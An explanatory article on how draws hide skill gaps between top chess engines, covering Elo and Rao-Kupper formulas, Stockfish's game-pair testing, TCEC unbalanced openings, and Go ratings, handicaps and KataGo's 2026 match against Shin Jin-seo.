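Schröder's full study, *time odds matches*, covers 35,750 much faster games, with one processor core per engine. It gives the score and draw rate for each match, and the losses can be calculated from those. In all the matches below, the weaker side had two seconds per move. The ratings are approximate and come from Schröder's own list.

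| Engine | Rating | Stronger side's time per move | Weaker side loses | Draws | Weaker side wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 4 seconds | 13% | 83% | 3% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 16 seconds | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 16 seconds | 36% | 62% | 3% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 4 seconds | 36% | 57% | 8% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 4 seconds | 47% | 38% | 14% |

Stockfish 14 lost about half as often to an opponent with eight times its thinking time as Fruit did to an opponent with twice its time. Dragon lost to an opponent with eight times its time as often as Clover did to one with twice its time. The comparison is imperfect because doubling the thinking time may improve a strong engine's play less than a weaker one's.

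The opponent's strength still matters to an engine with two seconds per move. Stockfish's losses nearly doubled when its opponent's time went from four seconds to 16. Schröder concluded that engines rated around 3550 can still lose a significant number of games, so there was plenty of room for improvement. With five minutes for the game, an engine may be close to the level at which the opponent's strength stops mattering, but 23 games against a copy of itself can't establish this.

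Human players are well below that level. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, with three draws. In 2005 Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, drew one of six games against Hydra and lost the rest. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew four of six games against Deep Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Engines have since become so much stronger that Stockfish's developers think it is almost impossible to measure a rating on the human scale.

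In the Rao-Kupper formula, a defender's chance of surviving a given gap depends on m. With an underlying gap of 700 points, the weaker side loses about 95% of the games if m is 200. If m is 800, it loses 36% and draws nearly all the rest. In such a contest, m depends mostly on the weaker player's errors, because those make up most of the swings. A grandmaster playing an engine usually makes at least one losing mistake per game, so the engine doesn't have to create a winning position out of nothing. Another engine may make no such mistake in the whole game.

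The stronger side can, to some extent, steer the game towards positions where mistakes are likely, so Stockfish has to hold the draw in whatever positions its opponent can reach. These may be harder than the positions that come up when it plays itself.

### The rating of perfect play

If top engines can usually draw with anyone, there must be a limit to how far above them another player can be rated. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, has tried to work out that limit. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from his University at Buffalo seminar, starts by defining a strategy as "top-class" if it can expect at least 25% of the points against every possible opponent. A player who draws half the games and loses the other half just meets this standard.

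Suppose that Stockfish 17 is top-class. Then no opponent can score more than 75% against it, and the Elo formula converts this into a maximum rating gap:

400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) = 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191 points

Regan rounds this up to 200, puts the rating of perfect play in the 3800s, and considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range.

Regan calls it plausible, but not proven, that the best engines are top-class, assuming ordinary hardware, two hours per player plus 30 seconds per move, and a little randomness in the choice of moves. The randomness is essential because a deterministic engine always gives the same reply in the same situation. An opponent who knew the program could search in private for one game that it loses, then repeat those moves every time and score 100%. The rating gap would then have no limit, however few mistakes the engine made in ordinary games. With random variation, the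 opponent can't count on reaching the same losing position again.

The evidence for the 25% is indirect. Stockfish scored 36% against AlphaZero in 2017. In Schröder's tests, Stockfish 14 with one second per move scored 33% against itself with 16 seconds, and Dragon 2.5 scored just under 26%. None of these opponents was perfect, and none was searching for weaknesses in one particular program. "Every possible opponent" includes players who know all of the engine's code, which is a far harder test than engines have faced in tournaments.

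Even if the premise is true, a limit on ratings doesn't limit skill. In the Rao-Kupper model with m = 800, a player who is 800 points better wins half the games and draws nearly all the others. That is a score of 75%, which looks like a gap of 191 points. A perfect player could therefore be far better than Stockfish 17 and still be within Regan's limit. The limit would also give little reassurance to a defender who must not lose, because a top-class player may lose half its games to a perfect one.

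Regan's earlier estimates were lower. *chess knightmare and turings dream* (2012) suggested that perfect play might be rated as low as 3600. It argued that if Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, could draw just two games in a hundred against a perfect player, the perfect player's rating would never rise above 3500. The exact limit depends on the version of the Elo formula. Two draws in a hundred games is a 1% score, which implies a gap of about 660 points on the normal curve and about 800 in the Bradley-Terry version. Anand was rated about 2790, so the limit would be roughly 3450 or 3590. After AlphaZero's match, *truth from zero* still estimated no more than 3500 or 3600, and acknowledged that many people thought this too low. Stockfish's developers mention rating lists that put version 15.1 above 4000. Those lists use a different pool of opponents, so they don't refute Regan. But his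 estimate for perfect play, like any other rating, is meaningful only within its own pool.

Regan has also estimated the rating of perfect play by fitting a line to players' ratings and the quality of their moves, then extending it to perfection. The estimates vary widely. In the University at Buffalo notes, a 100% match with the engine's first choices corresponds to a rating above 5000, but strong engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time, and a 75% match gives a rating within the reasonable range. When he used the average size of a player's errors instead, zero error corresponded to only 3193 in games from the second half of 2024. A curved fit to the January 2025 data gave about 3500, and games from an online blitz tournament gave over 4600 on that site's own rating scale.

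A rating of 3193 for perfect play can't be right if engines are already rated hundreds of points higher. The most likely cause of the error is the engine Regan used to judge the moves. In the limited mode he used, it plays at only about 3100 to 3200, so it can't reliably distinguish better moves from worse ones above that level. Regan warns that any estimate above 3100 from these data needs support from other evidence.

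## How a real gap disappears from chess results

The Stockfish developers give the example of a match in which one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The result is convincing because, if the engines were equally good, an engine picked in advance would win at least 19 of the 21 decisive games in only about one in 9,000 such matches. But the winner scored 58.5 points out of 100, which the Elo formula converts into a rating gap of only about 60 points.

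A match with no draws that ended 59 to 41 would give almost the same gap, 63 points. It would be much weaker evidence, because an engine no better than its opponent would do at least that well about once in 23 matches. The Elo formula gives similar gaps for the two results because it uses only the average score. It doesn't account for how much the score varies by chance, and draws greatly reduce that variation.

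One correction is to divide the winner's lead by the typical variation between games. In the first match, the winner averages 0.085 points per game above an even score, and a typical game deviates from that average by 0.21 points, so the lead is 0.40 typical deviations. In the match without draws, the lead is 0.09 points and the typical deviation is 0.49 points, which gives 0.18.

Apart from a scale factor, this is the "normalized Elo" that Stockfish uses in Fishtest, its system for testing proposed engine changes on volunteers' computers. The advantage, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, is that when testers set their pass and fail thresholds in normalized Elo, the expected length of a test depends only on those thresholds, whatever the draw rate or the openings.

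Normalizing still requires some decisive games to work with, and two top engines starting from the normal position may not produce any.

### Starting close to a win

Jeroen Noomen chooses openings for the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose "superfinal" is a 100-game match between the season's two best engines. *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available* (Noomen, 2021) describes two 100-game matches between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine built around a large neural network that runs on graphics processors. When the engines chose their own openings, all 100 games were draws. When they started from roughly balanced openings, each engine won two games and the other 96 were draws.

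With so few decisive games, an accident can settle the match. Uski's *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* reports a 100-game blitz match in which the engines again chose their own openings. Leela won by 50.5 to 49.5, but Stockfish lost one game on time in a position it was winning. If it had won that game, it would have won the match by the same margin. In that season's superfinal, which had more thinking time and unbalanced openings, Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5.

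An unbalanced opening makes the engines start from a position that is already close to a win for one side. The Rao-Kupper formula shows why this helps. In the earlier example, where the underlying gap d was 200 points and the drawing margin m was 800, the results from a balanced opening showed a gap of only 10 points. Now let the opening give one side a head start b, also in rating points. If b is 800, it cancels the margin. With the favoured side, the stronger engine's chance of winning is

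1 / (1 + 10^((m − d − b)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 76%

With the other side, its chance of losing is

1 / (1 + 10^((m + d − b)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) ≈ 24%

Nearly all the remaining games are draws. The stronger engine averages a 63% score across White and Black, a gap of 92 points in plain Elo. That is less than half of the underlying 200 points, but nine times the gap with the balanced opening.

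The engines finish level if the head start is too small, because both games from the opening are drawn, or if it is too large, because the favoured side wins both games and each engine plays that side once. Openings are most informative when the favoured side has about an even chance of winning.

Noomen (2025) explains in *TCEC 28 superfinal book* how the organisers looked for such positions for the 2025 superfinal. The candidates came from grandmasters' games and from Unbalanced Human Openings, a collection by the engine tester Stefan Pohl. According to Pohl, Fishtest once used a version of it too. A helper used a script to analyse hundreds of lines, and Stockfish and Leela each examined the candidates for around 7 to 10 minutes on a very fast computer.

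Noomen then selected 50 openings, most with an evaluation between 0.90 and 1.10. On the September 2026 fit described earlier, 0.90 corresponds to a 38% chance of winning and 1.10 to 62%. Two openings favoured Black.

This target is easy to miss. Noomen found that Stockfish's evaluation of an opening could move by as much as 0.3 within a short time. On the same fit, the favoured side has an 82% chance of winning if the opening's true evaluation is 0.3 above the target, and an 18% chance if it is 0.3 below. About half of the openings in the second 2023 superfinal had evaluations much higher or lower than Noomen had expected, so others with faster hardware now help.

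### Playing both sides

The engines play each opening twice and swap colours, so that neither always gets the better side of an unbalanced opening. An engine can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points from this game pair, and Fishtest counts how many pairs end with each of these five scores. Its developers call this the pentanomial model.

My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes several pairs from the end of the 2025 match:

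- In one line of the French Defence, White won both games, so each engine scored 1.
- In another French line, Leela won with White and then held a draw with Black, which gave it the pair by 1.5 to 0.5.
- In an Old Benoni, Leela could only draw with White. Stockfish won with White and took the pair.
- A Caro-Kann produced two draws and another tie.

Stockfish finished with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. Sixteen of its losses came in openings that it also won when it played the other side. Stockfish won 19 of the two-game pairs, Leela won 5, and 26 were tied. One of Stockfish's pair wins was partly luck, because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably through a bug.

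Counting pairs also makes the result more precise. If we treat the match as 100 separate games, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 3.7 points, so Stockfish's score of 7.5 points above even is about two standard errors from an even result. But much of the variation between games comes from which engine had the better side, and this cancels within a pair. If we count 50 pairs instead, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points, and the same margin is more than three standard errors. The Fishtest developers say that the five-way count saves a substantial amount of computing compared with counting wins, draws and losses.

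### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The Stockfish developers played Stockfish 14 (2021) against Stockfish 17 (2024) to see how the measured gap changes with the openings and the thinking time. Each match had 35,840 game pairs. The balanced openings came from a set of three-move lines, and the unbalanced ones were of the same general type as Pohl's.

The table gives each pair's score from Stockfish 17's point of view. The short time limit was 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the long one was six times as much.

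| Openings | Time limit | 2 points | 1.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 points | Elo gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | short | 3,139 | 16,012 | 16,073 | 610 | 6 | 108 |
| Balanced | long | 1,196 | 12,279 | 22,234 | 131 | 0 | 72 |
| Unbalanced | short | 3,291 | 25,598 | 6,509 | 432 | 10 | 165 |
| Unbalanced | long | 1,316 | 29,060 | 5,269 | 194 | 1 | 164 |

From balanced openings, the Elo gap fell by a third when both engines had six times as long to think, even though the newer engine, Stockfish 17, won a larger share of the decisive pairs. At the short limit, it won 19,151 pairs and lost 616, or about 31 wins for every loss. At the long limit, it won 13,475 and lost 131, or about 103 wins for every loss. The gap shrank because the share of tied pairs rose from 45% to 62%, which pulled the average score towards 50%.

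From unbalanced openings at the long limit, Stockfish 17 won 30,376 pairs (about 85%), tied 5,269 and lost 195. The Elo gap was 164 points, nearly the same as at the short limit.

Even this steady figure doesn't show all of the change, because unbalanced openings make it hard to score above 75%. If the stronger engine wins every game with the favoured side and draws every game with the other, it scores 1.5 points out of 2 in every pair, or 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points. To score more, it would have to win from the worse side, against an opponent that starts close to winning. At the long limit, 81% of the pairs ended 1.5 to 0.5 in Stockfish 17's favour. It lost fewer than half as many pairs as at the short limit and tied fewer, but it also won both games of a pair less often, 1,316 times instead of 3,291. These changes nearly cancel out in the average score.

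#### A measure based on pairs

The developers therefore use another number, which they call normalized game pair Elo. (It is a different calculation from the normalized Elo that sets Fishtest's thresholds.) Write n₂ for the number of pairs in which an engine scores 2 points, n₁.₅ for those in which it scores 1.5, and so on. The formula is then

100 × log₁₀((2n₂ + n₁.₅) / (2n₀ + n₀.₅))

The top of the fraction counts the engine's wins and the bottom counts its losses, both excluding pairs in which each side won one game. Pairs with two draws add nothing to either count, so tied pairs don't affect the fraction.

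For the balanced openings at the long limit, this gives

(2 × 1,196 + 12,279) / (2 × 0 + 131) = 14,671 / 131 ≈ 112

and 100 × log₁₀ 112 is about 205. For the unbalanced openings it gives

(2 × 1,316 + 29,060) / (2 × 1 + 194) = 31,692 / 196 ≈ 162

which comes to about 221. In ordinary Elo, the gap from unbalanced openings was more than twice as large as the gap from balanced ones. On the pair measure it is only 8% larger. At the short limit the pair measure was about 155 from balanced openings and 185 from unbalanced ones, so both sets of openings agree that the gap grew with thinking time.

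The Rao-Kupper formula helps to explain why the openings matter so little here. To win a pair from an unbalanced opening, an engine usually has to win with the favoured side and avoid losing with the other. To lose the pair, it has to fail to win with the favoured side and lose with the other. The ratio between the chances of these two outcomes equals the odds of winning with the favoured side divided by the odds of losing with the other:

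10^((d + b − m)/400) / 10^((b − d − m)/400) = 10^(2d/400)

The head start b and the margin m appear in both the top and bottom of the ratio, so they cancel and leave only the gap d. A more unbalanced opening makes it easier to win with the good side and easier to lose with the bad side, by the same factor. A wider drawing margin makes both harder by the same factor. Including the less common results, such as wins from the worse side, gives the same ratio when they are weighted as in the developers' formula. In the Rao-Kupper model, the pair measure is therefore exactly half the underlying gap, for any opening and any margin.

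The engines don't follow the model exactly. The measure still differed between the two sets of openings by 16 points at the long limit and 30 at the short one, and with this many pairs, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The developers describe the measure as only nearly independent of the openings.

The scale is also conventional, so 205 on this measure doesn't mean 205 ordinary rating points. Under the Rao-Kupper formula, the results from the balanced openings would imply an underlying gap of 410 points at the long limit. Davidson's formula, which Laskos found to fit engine games better, would give nearly 800. The size of the gap is much less certain than the direction of the change.

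#### How much extra time the older engine needs

The developers used time odds to measure the gap, giving Stockfish 14 more and more thinking time to find how much it needed to score evenly. An even score is a gap of zero on any rating formula, so the result doesn't depend on which formula the testers use.

When Stockfish 17 had the short time limit, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match it. With exactly six times as long, Stockfish 14 was 7 points behind from unbalanced openings and 5 points ahead from balanced ones. When Stockfish 17 had the long limit, the developers estimated that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long. They extrapolated that figure, because the most they gave Stockfish 14 was eight times as long, and it still lost.

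That last match shows how little plain Elo can reveal. The older engine had eight times as much thinking time. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 2,169 pairs and lost 722, a ratio of three to one. But 92% of the pairs were tied, so its rating lead was only 7 points, and the ratings alone would make the two engines look practically equal. From unbalanced openings, under the same conditions, its lead was 46 points.

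The rise from 6 times to 16 overstates how much the gap grew, because doubling an engine's thinking time helps less when it already has longer to think. From unbalanced openings, quadrupling Stockfish 14's time reduced the gap on the pair measure by 145 points when Stockfish 17 had the short limit and by 123 when it had the long one. But that gap was also larger at the long limit before Stockfish 14 got any extra time, so the smaller benefit of extra time explains only part of the rise.

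#### Openings matter more for stronger engines

The effect of the openings also depends on how good the engines are. In another experiment, the developers ran a tournament between Stockfish versions 7 to 15, giving each player only five seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. They repeated the tournament with an unbalanced set of openings, the three-move set, and a set of lines eight moves long.

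| Step | Unbalanced openings | Three-move openings | Eight-move openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 7 to version 8 | 96 points | 97 points | 87 points |
| Version 14 to version 15 | 74 points | 50 points | 42 points |

The choice of openings made little difference for the older versions, but for the newer ones the same improvement looked nearly twice as large from unbalanced openings as from the eight-move lines. Across all versions, the three-move set showed a slightly larger gap than the unbalanced set, 661 points against 628. Unbalanced openings therefore matter most when both engines are good enough to draw most of their games from a level start, and they don't inflate every rating difference.

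### The engine championship

Draws became less common in the TCEC superfinals as organisers kept responding to the problem. In the 2018–19 superfinal, Stockfish won 10 games, lost 9 and drew 81. It drew 63 games in each of two superfinals in 2022, and 43 against Leela in 2025. In the superfinal that ended in April 2026, 36 of the 100 games were draws.

Over roughly the same period, the share of draws in correspondence world championship finals rose to more than 90%. In TCEC, Noomen and the other selectors made the openings riskier, because openings with a small advantage had come to produce two draws almost every time. The engines didn't become worse at defending. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* describes each season's Stockfish as noticeably stronger than the one before. The number of draws in a superfinal therefore depends heavily on the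 selectors' choice of openings, and you can't use it to tell how close the engines are.

Riskier openings also produce more pairs in which each engine wins once. There were 2 such pairs out of 50 in the 2021 superfinal that Noomen described, 8 in the second 2022 superfinal, and 16 in 2025. These pairs separate the engines no better than two draws would. Noomen still prefers them to draws because they are more exciting to watch, so the best openings for spectators differ slightly from the best openings for measuring a skill gap.

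Single wins have become a poor guide to the weaker engine's strength for the same reason. In the first 2022 superfinal, Stockfish lost nine games to KomodoDragon, but Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* notes that it didn't lose an opening. Each time KomodoDragon won, Stockfish won from the same side in the other game. Later that year Stockfish beat Leela by 27 wins to 10, or by 19 to 2 when each pair of games is counted as one result.

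In the 2026 superfinal, the first in many seasons without Leela, Stockfish played Reckless, a relative newcomer. Stockfish won 59 to 41, according to Chessdom, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a gap of 63 points, compared with 53 for the 2025 result. The larger gap doesn't show that Reckless was weaker than Leela, because the openings were different and Stockfish had changed too.

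Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 50 games individually. Stockfish led 28.5 to 21.5. Of the 25 openings, Stockfish won 8, Reckless won 1, and 16 were tied. In 5 of the ties both games were drawn, and in the other 11 each engine won once. No opening produced wins for both White and Black. The opening largely determined which side could win, and the engines differed mainly in how often they won with the favored side and drew with the other.

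The same was true in the 2026 Premier Division, which decides who reaches the superfinal. A participant in the TalkChess thread *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026) counted 89 wins, all by White, in the 222 games that finished without a crash.

Even paired results are unreliable in small numbers. The organisers had to restart the 2026 superfinal because a faulty build of Reckless was running too slowly. TalkChess forum members noted that after seven pairs, Stockfish had led the slow version by five pairs to none and the corrected version by two to none. The slower speed may have hurt Reckless, but another member pointed out that five wins could easily be due to chance or a run of openings that suited one engine. Fishtest uses tens of thousands of games for this reason.

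### The 2026 releases

The Stockfish developers use the same methods to measure the improvements they announce. In their tests, Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. They reported that Stockfish 19, released on 5 September, gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Both gains are maximums, and the Stockfish 17 experiment shows how much a rating gain depends on the test conditions.

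Hardly any of this would be visible in games played from the normal starting position with plenty of time to think. Suppose that 98.5% of the games between versions 18 and 19 were draws, close to the rates between top engines of similar strength, and that version 19 won three games for every one it lost. In 1,000 games it would score about 11 wins, 4 losses and 985 draws. That is a rating gap of less than 3 points and a lead of only about two standard errors. One engine can therefore be clearly better than the other, and continue to improve, while 98.5% of their games are still draws.

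## Go, where almost every game has a winner

In Go, a player who finishes ahead by any margin wins. In chess, two versions of Stockfish can differ clearly in skill and still draw 98 of 100 games, because the better one's lead is usually too small to force checkmate.

Black plays first, and the players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround empty areas and to capture the opponent's stones by enclosing them. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones left on the board plus the empty points they surround. Japanese and Korean rules count surrounded points and captured stones instead, which usually gives nearly the same margin. The higher score wins, whether by 1 point or 100.

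Moving first is worth about 7 points to Black. To make up for this, White receives extra points, called komi, which are 7.5 in China and 6.5 in Japan and Korea. The half point rules out ties because the scores on the board are whole numbers. A few games still end without a winner, because New Zealand's rules set komi at 7, which allows ties, and Japanese rules don't forbid every kind of endlessly repeating position.

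*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, shows a game that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training. White won by half a point after several battles and a complicated fight over a repeating capture. In chess, such a slim advantage would normally have led to a draw.

In the Rao-Kupper formula, the drawing margin m is zero for Go. With an underlying gap of 200 points, the stronger player therefore wins 76% of games, compared with 3% when m is 800. This also makes small gaps easy to measure. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the current best if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 35 Elo points, but over 400 games it is two standard errors from an even result. DeepMind could detect this gap without using unbalanced openings.

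### One rank means more among strong players

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. In the European Go Federation's rating system, one rank is 100 points and 1 dan is 2100. A 100-point gap gives different odds of winning at different levels, so these are not Elo points.

The federation introduced its present formula in April 2021, according to an announcement in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. The documentation of a software library, docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, gives the formula as code. Written out for players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, it is

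P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − R_A) / (3300 − R_B))^7)

When a 9 kyu player, rated 1200, plays a 10 kyu player, rated 1100, the fraction is 2100/2200. Its seventh power is 0.72, so the stronger player's chance of winning is 1/1.72, or 58%. When a 6 dan player, rated 2600, plays a 5 dan player, rated 2500, the fraction is 700/800. Its seventh power is 0.39, so the stronger player's chance is 72%.

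| Ratings | Stronger player wins | Equivalent gap in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 v 100 (19 kyu v 20 kyu) | 56% | 39 |
| 1200 v 1100 (9 kyu v 10 kyu) | 58% | 57 |
| 2200 v 2100 (2 dan v 1 dan) | 65% | 106 |
| 2600 v 2500 (6 dan v 5 dan) | 72% | 162 |
| 3000 v 2900 (top professionals) | 88% | 350 |

The federation's earlier formula followed the same pattern. According to the European Go Database, stronger players play more consistently, so they beat opponents one rank below them more often than weaker players do.

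In Go, a gap of one rank corresponds to one extra stone on the board, which is worth about 14 points at any level. Beginners make errors that lose far more than 14 points, so the weaker player often wins anyway. Experts make smaller errors, so 14 points usually decide the game. Consistent play therefore makes the stronger player more likely to win at a given rank gap, whereas in chess it makes draws more common.

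The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission*, a report on planned changes to the rating system, gives a 5 dan player about a 20% chance against someone one rank stronger, while the formula then in use gave 28%. According to a participant in *New EGF algorithm implemented*, a forum discussion of the change, the original curve was more of a guess because little data existed in 1996, whereas the new one fits recorded results.

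Another participant objected that wrongly rated players would distort those results. Suppose the weaker player wins 20% of games at some rating gap, but a fifth of those games are really between equally strong players. Then the weaker player wins only 12.5% of the other games. The objector later simulated ordinary fluctuations in players' ratings and found that they had a negligible effect on the curve. Ratings that are wrong for longer periods could still matter, mostly at large gaps.

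### The AlphaGo Zero matches

In October 2017, DeepMind published match results for two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The first, trained for three days, won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48. The second version had a larger network and trained for 40 days. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

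Without draws, the 89–11 result converts directly into an Elo gap:

400 × log₁₀(89/11) ≈ 363 points

With 100 games, the 95% confidence range is about 250 to 490 points. DeepMind held a separate tournament at five seconds per move, which gave the two programs ratings of 5185 and 4858. That 327-point gap is well within the range.

The 100–0 result can't be converted in this way because a perfect score over 100 games sets only a lower bound on the rating gap, of about 600 points. A gap of 1,200 points would produce that score 90% of the time, and a gap of 2,000 points almost always.

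AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739 in DeepMind's tournament, 1,446 points below the 40-day version. At that gap, the weaker program would win about one game in 4,100. DeepMind didn't play thousands of games between the two to check this, so the figure comes from adding up smaller gaps between other programs.

Most of the games in AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish that year were draws, but AlphaGo Zero's two matches had none, so the stronger program lost none of its advantage to draws.

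### Where Go programs stand now

KataGo, a free program that volunteers help to train by donating computer time, is now the usual benchmark. It is still improving, according to the 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5. Its latest major release added support for transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Its developers describe transformers as generally much stronger for the same amount of computing.

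KataGo has never played AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind hasn't released that program. In 2020 KataGo's creator thought KataGo was probably already stronger. One recent network has a provisional rating above 14,000 on KataGo's own scale, but AlphaGo Zero's 5185 comes from a different rating pool, so comparing the two ratings doesn't show which program is stronger.

Top humans no longer beat such programs in even games unless they exploit unusual weaknesses. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016, and Ke Jie lost all three of his in 2017. Like the 100–0 result, an even match now would show little more than that the gap is large.

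### Measuring the gap in stones

A handicap avoids this problem. The weaker player takes Black and starts with several stones on the board, and White gets only half a point of komi. The players can adjust the number of stones until each wins about half the games. The steps are much finer than in chess, where the smallest piece a player can give up is a pawn. Players can make adjustments smaller than a stone by changing the komi one point at a time.

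The first handicap stone is worth half as much as each of the others, because Black would have moved first anyway and gains only the 7 points of komi that White no longer receives. Each further stone adds about 14 points. H stones therefore make up for a gap of H − 0.5 ranks, and the European formula adds 100 × (H − 0.5) to the weaker player's rating.

A Go player rated 1850 has about a 3% chance of beating one rated 2400 without a handicap. A five-stone handicap is worth 450 rating points, which reduces the gap to 100 and raises the weaker player's chance to 32%. A sixth stone would give both players an equal chance.

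#### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He resigned the first after 245 moves (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). Two days later he won by 4.5 points, which 천 called the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game (*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026). He then won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 강 (*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

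PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap, which makes the result sound like a victory on equal terms. The time limits also favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points, somewhat less than the 21 that the rule above suggests. In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo fewer chances to catch up.

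If a two-stone handicap made the match fair, KataGo is about one and a half ranks stronger than the best human under these conditions. But three games are weak evidence, because a 2–1 score is compatible, at the 95% level, with any chance of winning each game between 9% and 99%. The fair handicap could easily be one stone or three.

#### Why so few stones?

Some observers were surprised that two stones were enough, since KataGo was expected to win almost every even game. How surprising this is depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, collected estimates ranging from about 50 points on one Go server, where the typical player is a middling amateur, to about 300 for professionals. The professional figure comes from statistics in which one extra point of komi changed the winner in 3.1% of games. That is worth about 22 Elo points, which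 Labelle multiplied by 14, the number of komi points in a stone. The American Go Association instead assumes about 270 Elo points at every level, which Labelle considers clearly too high for weak players.

If Shin were as strong as AlphaGo Lee and KataGo were as strong as the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, the gap between them would be 1,446 Elo points, or more than five ranks at a constant 270 points per rank. A two-stone handicap would make up only one and a half of those ranks, and Shin would win about one game in 400.

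The European formula gives a much smaller distance, because each rank spans more Elo points the closer a player is to 3300. If Shin is rated 3000, about where Labelle places top professionals, KataGo would be at about 3209, or 2.1 ranks higher. A conversion on a Go forum gave a similar distance. In *Revised European go ratings*, gennan estimated in 2017 that AlphaGo Lee was equivalent to a 12 dan professional and AlphaGo Zero to a 20 dan professional, although the actual scale stops at 9 dan. Professional grades are only about 0.3 ranks apart on the federation's scale, so the eight grades between the two programs make about 2.4 ranks.

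Even so, the current European formula gives Shin only a 3% chance in each two-stone game. The commission had earlier proposed the same formula with 3200 instead of 3300 and a power of 6 instead of 7, which makes the games exactly even. Both versions are based on the results of European players far below this level, so neither can be trusted here. The match is better evidence than either version, and it suggests that a gap of well over a thousand Elo points can amount to only about two stones.

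#### From engines to perfect play

The traditional estimate, which Labelle also cites, is that a perfect player would be three ranks above top professionals. If KataGo is one and a half ranks above them, perfect play is another one and a half ranks away, or about 21 points per game. This figure is very rough, because the traditional estimate was players' opinion before any program could beat them, and the estimate of KataGo's lead from the match could be off by a rank in either direction. KataGo would also be stronger with more than 20 seconds per move.

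Nobody has measured where the limit is, but the current European formula happens to agree with the traditional estimate, since no rating can reach 3300, which is three ranks above Labelle's level for top professionals. The commission's earlier constants would put the limit only two ranks above that level.

### A ceiling without draws

Skill in Go must have a ceiling, because the board is finite and a player can't do better than perfect play. When both sides play perfectly, the game always ends with the same margin on the board, which is the fair komi. If the actual komi is half a point higher, White wins every game between perfect players, and if it is half a point lower, Black does.

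Computers have found the fair komi for some small boards. In 2002 a program by the researcher Erik van der Werf proved that Black can win all 25 points of a five-by-five board by starting in the centre, so the fair komi is 25 points. With the usual 7.5, a perfect Black would never lose.

On the nine-by-nine board, there is strong evidence, but no proof, that the best play is near a ceiling. KataGo's developers publish large collections of analysed openings for this size, with a whole-number komi that allows ties. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* describes the 2026 edition, which is about 70% larger than the previous one. Most openings previously judged to be draws were still judged to be draws, and many inferior moves had shifted closer to a certain win or a certain loss. Some evaluations changed a lot, so the analysis isn't finished, but the overall pattern is what we would expect near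 a ceiling, where nearly every position has settled on a fixed result.

The best estimate of the fair komi on the full board is 7 points, based on professional and computer games. Under Chinese rules it is almost certainly odd. The two players' scores add up to 361 unless a local standoff leaves some points belonging to nobody, and two whole numbers with an odd total differ by an odd amount. Human results give a slightly lower value. Black was winning 51.855% of games in Japan when the komi there was 5.5, which is why the Japanese association raised it in 2002. If each point of komi changes the result of 3.1% of games, an even split would have needed a komi of about 6.1.

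If the fair komi is 7, then between perfect players Black would always win at a komi of 6.5 and White would always win at 7.5. That one-point difference would decide every game between perfect players, but it decides about 3 in 100 games between professionals, so professionals are still far from perfect play.

Saturation, the state in which more skill no longer changes the results, thus looks different in Go. Top chess engines reach it by drawing both games of a pair, whereas perfect Go players would each win one. The same happens in chess when two engines start from an opening so unbalanced that the same side always wins.

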